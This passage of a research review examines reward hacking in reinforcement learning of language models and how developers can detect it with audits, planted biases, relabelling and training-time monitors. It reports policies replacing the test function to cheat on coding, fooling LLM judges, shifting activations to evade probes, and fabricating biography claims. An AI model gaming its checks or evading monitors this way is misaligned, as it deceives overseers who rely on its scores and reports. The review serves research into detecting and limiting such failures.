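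Accuracy was 7.5 points higher with four hops and 11.1 points higher with five than it was for a model fine-tuned on all the questions without reinforcement learning. Most of that gain may not come from the graph. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning alone gave 70.9% accuracy. Reinforcement learning with only the rewards for right and wrong answers raised this to 79.5%, and the path reward raised it to 82.2%, so about 9 of the 11 points gained in these tests came without the path reward. Kansal and Jha give only overall accuracy for these tests, so it is unclear how much the path reward helped on longer chains.

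The path reward also measures mentions, so a model can earn it by mentioning the right entities even if it gets the links between them wrong. A wrong answer with full coverage earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a correct answer with no coverage. In a response that the researchers present as successful five-hop reasoning, the model says that a 17-year-old patient is "not yet of childbearing age". Neither part of the reward would penalise that statement.

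The 14-billion-parameter model was most accurate on five-hop questions, at 89%, so the number of hops may be a poor measure of difficulty for it. The training questions, test questions and path reward all came from the same graph. Memorising chains probably doesn't explain the results, because only 1% of test questions contained a chain of three links that also appeared in training. But the test covers new combinations of stored facts, while a shop's assistant would have to handle a new fact when the returns policy changes.

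### New users and later periods

A change of users can alter what the policy has to do and what the users' reactions mean. Some evidence suggests that gains from training can carry over to new tasks. For VerIF, Peng and colleagues trained a policy only on single requests in English, and it still improved by nearly 14 points on the third turn of multilingual conversations.

User reactions may generalize less well. A reward model trained to treat praise from WildChat users as a sign of a good response could reward the wrong responses on LMSYS, where some of the praised conversations were attempts to break the chatbot's safety rules. A developer can test for this by keeping all conversations from some users, and from the most recent months, out of the training data and testing on them. A random split is a much easier test because it puts conversations from the same people and the same weeks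 in both the training and test data.

### The same questions, later in training

Holding the prompts fixed while the policy trains helps show how new responses affect a reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*, a study concurrent with that of Mahmoud and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, a set of research questions. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers.

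In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%. The test prompts stayed the same, so the widening gap must come from changes in the responses.

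A judge that was always too harsh would lower the whole curve without making it fall late in training. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes, and nobody checked its verdicts against people's. But the late science answers were obviously faulty. They were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran into the length limit.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by dropping a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They used the same reduced rubric for all sixteen responses to a prompt, since responses graded on different criteria wouldn't be comparable. They suggest that dropping criteria works by making answers that do well on a single criterion a less reliable source of reward. For example, one response might lead its rivals by 5 points on one criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of five.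 If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2.5 points on average. But the first lead is either 0 or 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.1. They offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it is the cause.

The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
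|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are too small to trust. When the researchers repeated one of these runs, the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. The 7-point gain in science with the largest model is more convincing, although it also comes from single runs.

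Even there, dropout only slowed the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The scores on the training prompts did not reflect this decline. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, GPT-4o-mini awarded 94.8% of the rubric's weight without dropout and 95.7% with half the criteria dropped.

Some criteria are nearly the same, so dropping one may leave a near-duplicate in place. Dropping half the criteria independently removes both members of such a pair only a quarter of the time, while dropping similar criteria as a block removes both half the time. In the researchers' comparisons, block dropping raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is measured against the disappointing repeat run.

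### What people want and what triggers the signals

A reward model could learn to recognise responses that people want or responses that trigger the proxy signals. The two give the same scores wherever the signals are right. If the shop's proxies favour the better reply in 98% of labelled comparisons, a model that imitates the proxies will be 98% accurate on them. More labels of the same kind help only in the other 2%, where the labels and proxies disagree. Even those disagreements can disappear if the labellers look up answers in the same outdated document as the fact-checker, because they will make the same mistakes.

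Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied this ambiguity experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means making several measurements report success when the real goal hasn't been met. They built four datasets, each with a trusted set of easy cases, in which every measurement is correct, and an untrusted set, in which all the measurements sometimes report success wrongly. A combined reward has the same structure if people can judge only the easy cases and proxies score the rest.

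One dataset consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, all three measurements succeed even though the robber has taken the diamond, because the robber leaves a rock that is just as hard and the protector's code has made the vault report the right shine and description.

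There are 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In the untrusted set, 40% are real successes, 10% are fake successes, and the rest fail at least one measurement. A classifier that only checks whether all three measurements succeed would be right on every trusted program and about 90% of the untrusted ones. But it would be useless for finding tampering, because it gives real and fake successes the same score.

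Roger and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. The simple classifier gets 0.5, the same as guessing. They hope that a model that can predict the measurements also internally represents what happened to the diamond, and that training on the trusted cases can bring out that information. The techniques they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

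The researchers wrote the tampering into the data by hand, and no model learned to do it. Something similar later happened in practice with Composer, whose broken tool calls removed likely failures from the data used to measure its success.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A reward model trained on flawed labels might also do better than the labels. In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a team at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels too. They measured success by

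gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on the weak labels and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and GPT-4's own ceiling. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 could evidently draw on what it already knew instead of copying all of its supervisor's mistakes. But results were particularly poor on the task closest to this subject, predicting the preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward model. The methods that helped on that task still left performance far below the ceiling.

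A strong model should be able to ignore random errors more easily than systematic ones. If a grader always favours long answers, for instance, the model can easily learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiment may understate how readily a strong model will imitate the errors of human supervisors. A large model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may be better at predicting people's mistakes than a small model's.

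A theoretical successor, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the student's performance and concludes that the weak supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated. It also concludes that the student shouldn't train for too long, because it will start to fit the supervisor's errors. For tasks with numerical outputs, the paper proves that the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. This result depends heavily on the proof's assumptions, since disagreement alone doesn't determine which of the two is right. For the shop, a large reward model might correct some of the proxies' random errors, but the outdated returns page would remain a problem.

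### The comparison that would settle the matter

None of these experiments trained one policy on human labels, one on proxies and one on both at equal cost, then had people judge all three on unfamiliar inputs. Pyatkin and colleagues compared a proxy with a combination on new constraints, but they had no policy trained on human labels alone, and programs and language models scored the outputs. Mu and colleagues' study of safety rules had human judges and a policy trained on human safety ratings, but the test requests fell under the same written rules as the training data. Kansal and Jha used no human preference labels.

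A human comparison costs about a dollar and an automatic check about a cent, so a $20,000 budget would buy 20,000 comparisons for the first policy, two million checks for the second, or 10,000 comparisons and a million checks for the third. These prices leave out the time people spend writing rules and maintaining documents, which the budget should also include.

People would then judge the policies in pairs on four sets of requests: familiar ones, new prompts, new rules or facts, and new users from a later period. They would do this once early in training and again late, because the difference between the two rounds shows the effect of new responses. Three pairings, four sets and two rounds make 24 comparisons. With 1,000 judgements for each, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. The 24,000 judgements would cost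 $24,000, more than the training budget for any one of the policies.

If the combined policy led on familiar requests but lost its lead on new rules or new users, it would probably have learned behaviour from the proxies that works only where they are accurate. If it led on all four sets early in training but lost that lead late, overoptimisation would be the more likely cause, and the developer could have stopped training sooner.

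## How can developers detect the gap and limit the damage?

To stop training in time, a developer has to notice when people like the responses less even though the reward is still rising. The reward won't show this, so the developer has to rely on judgements that aren't used in training.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose the shop is retraining its assistant and saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps.

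1. Before training, the shop sets aside real customer questions and chooses its judges. Some of them should be people who aren't applying the shop's policy.
2. At each checkpoint, the current policy answers the questions afresh. Replies saved from an earlier version would include no examples of Response D, the list of facts with a farewell.
3. The shop sends people a random sample of the replies. It adds an extra batch on which the signals disagree, such as replies with high proxy scores and a low human-label score. The random sample is still needed to catch mistakes that the signals share.
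4. People compare each reply with one from the best earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which or seeing any scores.
5. The shop plots the reward and the human win rate on the same chart. A win rate below 50% while the reward climbs is the warning sign.
6. The judgements stay out of the training data. If the shop later trains on them, it needs new ones for the next audit.

A falling win rate doesn't show what caused the fall. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest picking a suspicious habit in the late replies, counting it at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and closely reading the replies from where the count rises. For the shop, the habit might be the farewell. An auditor who reads only the final replies can't tell which checkpoint to go back to.

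### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the win rate from 50% to 45%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of comparisons is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At a dollar each, the comparisons cost about $780. Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. If the shop repeats the test at ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to as much as 40%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% per test brings this chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of comparisons to about 1,330 per checkpoint.

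Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 reveals another customer's address, a random sample of 780 replies has a 46% chance of including no such case, and the shop would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one. If a simple filter flags 2% of replies, including 80% of the failures, then one flagged reply in 25 is a failure, and reading 74 flagged replies gives the same 95% chance. Reading more flagged replies will never reveal the 20% of failures that the filter misses.

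The shop must keep the extra batch separate when it calculates the overall win rate. Suppose the signals disagree on 10% of questions, and the new policy wins 30% of comparisons on those questions and 52% on the rest. Its true win rate is 49.8%, but a sample split equally between the two groups would average 41% and set off a false alarm.

### Planting a bias to test the alarm

Nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins in an ordinary training run, which makes automatic detectors hard to test. Wang and colleagues therefore planted a known bias in the reward:

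R = clean score + 0.5b.

The clean score comes from a language model applying a rubric, and the bonus b is 1 if another grader finds a planted feature in the response. The features were particular words, a fixed structure, blessing phrases and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following or medical prompts with one feature per run, and in six of eight runs the policy learned to exploit it. They defined the start of hacking as the step when both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses passed set thresholds. This ranged from step 68 to step 478.

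Hacking tended to start sooner when the exploited feature was already about as common in good responses as in bad ones. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in bad ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The planted words and blessing phrases were about equally common in both, and hacking began by step 116. This is only a pattern across six runs, but it suggests monitoring habits that accompany good work, such as citing the shop's documents.

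The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a feature that may have changed, counts how often it appears and narrows down when the change began. The best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged sampled steps in isolation, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

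All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what it was. When the planted feature was a warm closing phrase, the agent blamed padding with commentary, and a developer who fixed that would have left the real bias in place. The agent also relies on change over time, so it could miss a fault present from the start. Because the clean score comes from the same rubric, the experiment can't test for requirements that the rubric leaves out.

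Ordinary benchmarks can also fail to show the damage. The policy that learned to praise itself on instruction-following prompts scored 23.7 on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general test with an automatic judge, it scored higher, 10.5 compared with 8.5.

### When the reward and the starting model disagree

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for trouble before the policy trains. They sample eight responses to each prompt from the starting model and compute

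conflict = | z_reward − z_model |.

Here z_reward is how far a response's reward lies from the average for that prompt, in standard deviations, and z_model is the same for its log-probability under the starting model. A response with a reward 1.5 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 1.0 below has a conflict of 2.5. The method selects prompts where the average conflict is high and the rankings of responses by reward and by log-probability disagree.

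To test this, the researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a smaller reward model for safety, using data on mostly different kinds of harm. They had GPT-4o relabel the selected responses, retrained the reward model on the new labels, and trained the policy against it. They did the same for helpfulness, using different parts of one dataset. Separate reward models scored the final policies. The table shows the results for the strictest selection.

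| Responses relabelled | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random selection of the same size | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High-conflict selection | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Relabeling high-conflict responses was more useful than relabeling random ones. Liu and colleagues found that stricter selection gave better results with fewer labels, and take this as a sign that the most extreme conflicts matter most. But results also improved when the random selections shrank by the same amount, so something other than conflict must explain part of the trend. No people supplied labels in these experiments, although the method's name refers to human feedback.

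A conflict can mean that the reward is wrong or that it is rightly correcting the model, so someone still has to judge the response. The score also uses the log-probability of the whole response, which falls as the response gets longer, so a reward that merely favours length will look like a conflict. The greater weakness is that the method treats agreement as safe. If neither the starting model nor the reward model accounts for the possibility that the laptop is faulty, the method will not detect the error.

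### A warning in the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose exploitation rate requires three strong judges at every check, also tested a diagnostic that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and measure how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it.

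If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted to, the gap moves towards zero.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the judges' score over training at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the judges' score had already begun to fall. In medical runs with the weak grader, at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the judges' score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the reward's peak. So the gap's peak is a good stopping point, though stopping late reduced the judges' score only slightly.

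The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it doesn't capture anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end, yet judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model. The method also needs written criteria that the policy can follow, so it doesn't apply directly to re-prompts or to a score learned from human choices.

### What each remedy can repair

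A grader may give credit for something that isn't in the response, or the reward may not measure what the customer needs at all, and the same remedy rarely fixes both problems.

| Remedy | If the measurement is faulty | If a requirement is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or a KL limit | Limits the harm but leaves the error | Limits the harm but leaves the omission |
| Relabelling current responses | Can correct a learned score | Helps only if the labellers know the requirement |
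| A floor that other scores can't offset | Inherits errors in the score it relies on | Helps once someone can state and measure the requirement |
| A monitor during training | Can penalise exploits it recognises | Helps only if the monitor checks the requirement |

Averaging several graders or dropping random rubric criteria can also weaken grader errors, but neither adds a missing requirement.

**Early stopping and KL limits.** If Mahmoud and colleagues had stopped their medical run with the weak grader at step 200, they would have avoided its later decline on HealthBench. The run with the strong grader was still improving at step 350, so a fixed limit of 200 steps would have given up some real progress. A KL penalty has a similar drawback, because it discourages a useful new habit, such as asking whether the laptop is faulty, as much as an equally large shift towards Response D. Mahmoud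 and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their runs and still saw reward hacking, but they didn't vary its strength, so their results don't show what a stricter limit would do. The policy can't learn to satisfy a stopping rule that isn't part of its reward, but a developer who uses one diagnostic to choose among many runs will tend to pick a run whose score on that diagnostic is too high.

**Relabelling.** If the reward model overrates D, people need to see and label D. Liu and colleagues sampled from the starting model, so the shop would have to repeat their procedure with samples from the current policy. Their harmfulness score is a poor measure of any loss in ordinary performance, since a policy could score well by refusing too often. The retrained reward model will also have its own errors, which the policy can learn to exploit in the next round.

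**Constraints.** The shop could set a floor of 0.60 on the human-label score, so that extra facts can't make up for failing to answer. If only the average has to reach 0.60, the policy that maximises the proxies can write D 55% of the time and A the rest, because A's human-label score is high enough to offset D's. If every reply has to reach 0.60, the floor becomes a gate, and gating removed most of the gain on new constraints in Pyatkin and colleagues' test. The policy can also learn to meet the floor by writing replies that the reward model overrates just enough to pass.

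### Monitors during training

A monitor checks for reward hacking and changes the reward when it finds any. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested two kinds of monitor on Qwen3-4B, with ten runs per set-up. One was a language-model judge that read the response, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that read the policy's internal activations.

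In the coding task, the policy could replace the function that tested its code. A passing solution earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a response flagged by the monitor lost 3. With either monitor, the policy still learned to cheat in most runs, and the final policies solved far fewer problems than policies trained without the loophole.

The judge was 86% accurate before training, but it detected only 67% of the cheating. The average reward for cheating was therefore 3.5 − 0.67 × 3 = 1.49. The average reward for an honest attempt, with a 35% chance of success and a 3.5% chance of a false alarm, was 1.45. Cheating thus earned a slightly higher reward even before the policy learned to evade the judge.

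The policy then learned to fool the judge. In the three runs the researchers checked, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges never used in training fell by 30–34% on the same responses. A second judge is therefore only a partial safeguard. The researchers suggest that the policy fooled the judge with explanations and printed test results, which became more common. The evidence for those tricks is weak, because their correlations with the judge's mistakes were only about −0.03. The trait most strongly linked to mistakes, opening directly with code, became less common.

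When trained against the probe, the policy first used kinds of cheating that the probe already missed, then changed its internal activations so that the probe detected less. Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the change in activations but not the cheating that the probe had always missed. Penalties can also be too strong. With a double penalty proportional to the monitor's score, the policy ended up writing only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

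The researchers then improved the monitors by setting them to flag more responses, using easier training prompts, and either choosing a stronger judge or dropping the responses that the probe flagged. They tested these changes on two other tasks. In medical chat, where the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the improved judge cut such agreement by 23 percentage points without reducing accuracy. The improved probe cut it by 22 points but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. In a check before training, the probe had also flagged 48% of acceptable responses to catch 75% of the bad ones, so dropping flagged responses may remove a lot of useful training data.

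The biography task is most similar to the shop's problem. Its reward adds up the number of claims (detail), the share of those claims that Wikipedia supports (correctness) and a language model's rating of quality. The researchers created the loophole by counting detail twice.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Detail counted once, no monitor | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
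| Detail counted twice, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Detail counted twice, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Detail counted twice, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Detail counted twice, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge prevented nearly all the fabrication, but counting detail once produced more accurate biographies without any monitor. That reward weights the three scores equally, yet their sum is still higher for the fabricated biographies (1.46) than for the more accurate ones (1.40). The policy trained on it could therefore have earned more by inventing facts, but it apparently didn't learn to do so in 200 steps.

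Wong and colleagues knew the loophole in every task and used labelled examples of it to set the thresholds for most of their monitors. In the laptop customer's case, someone at the shop would first have to realise that a laptop might be faulty.
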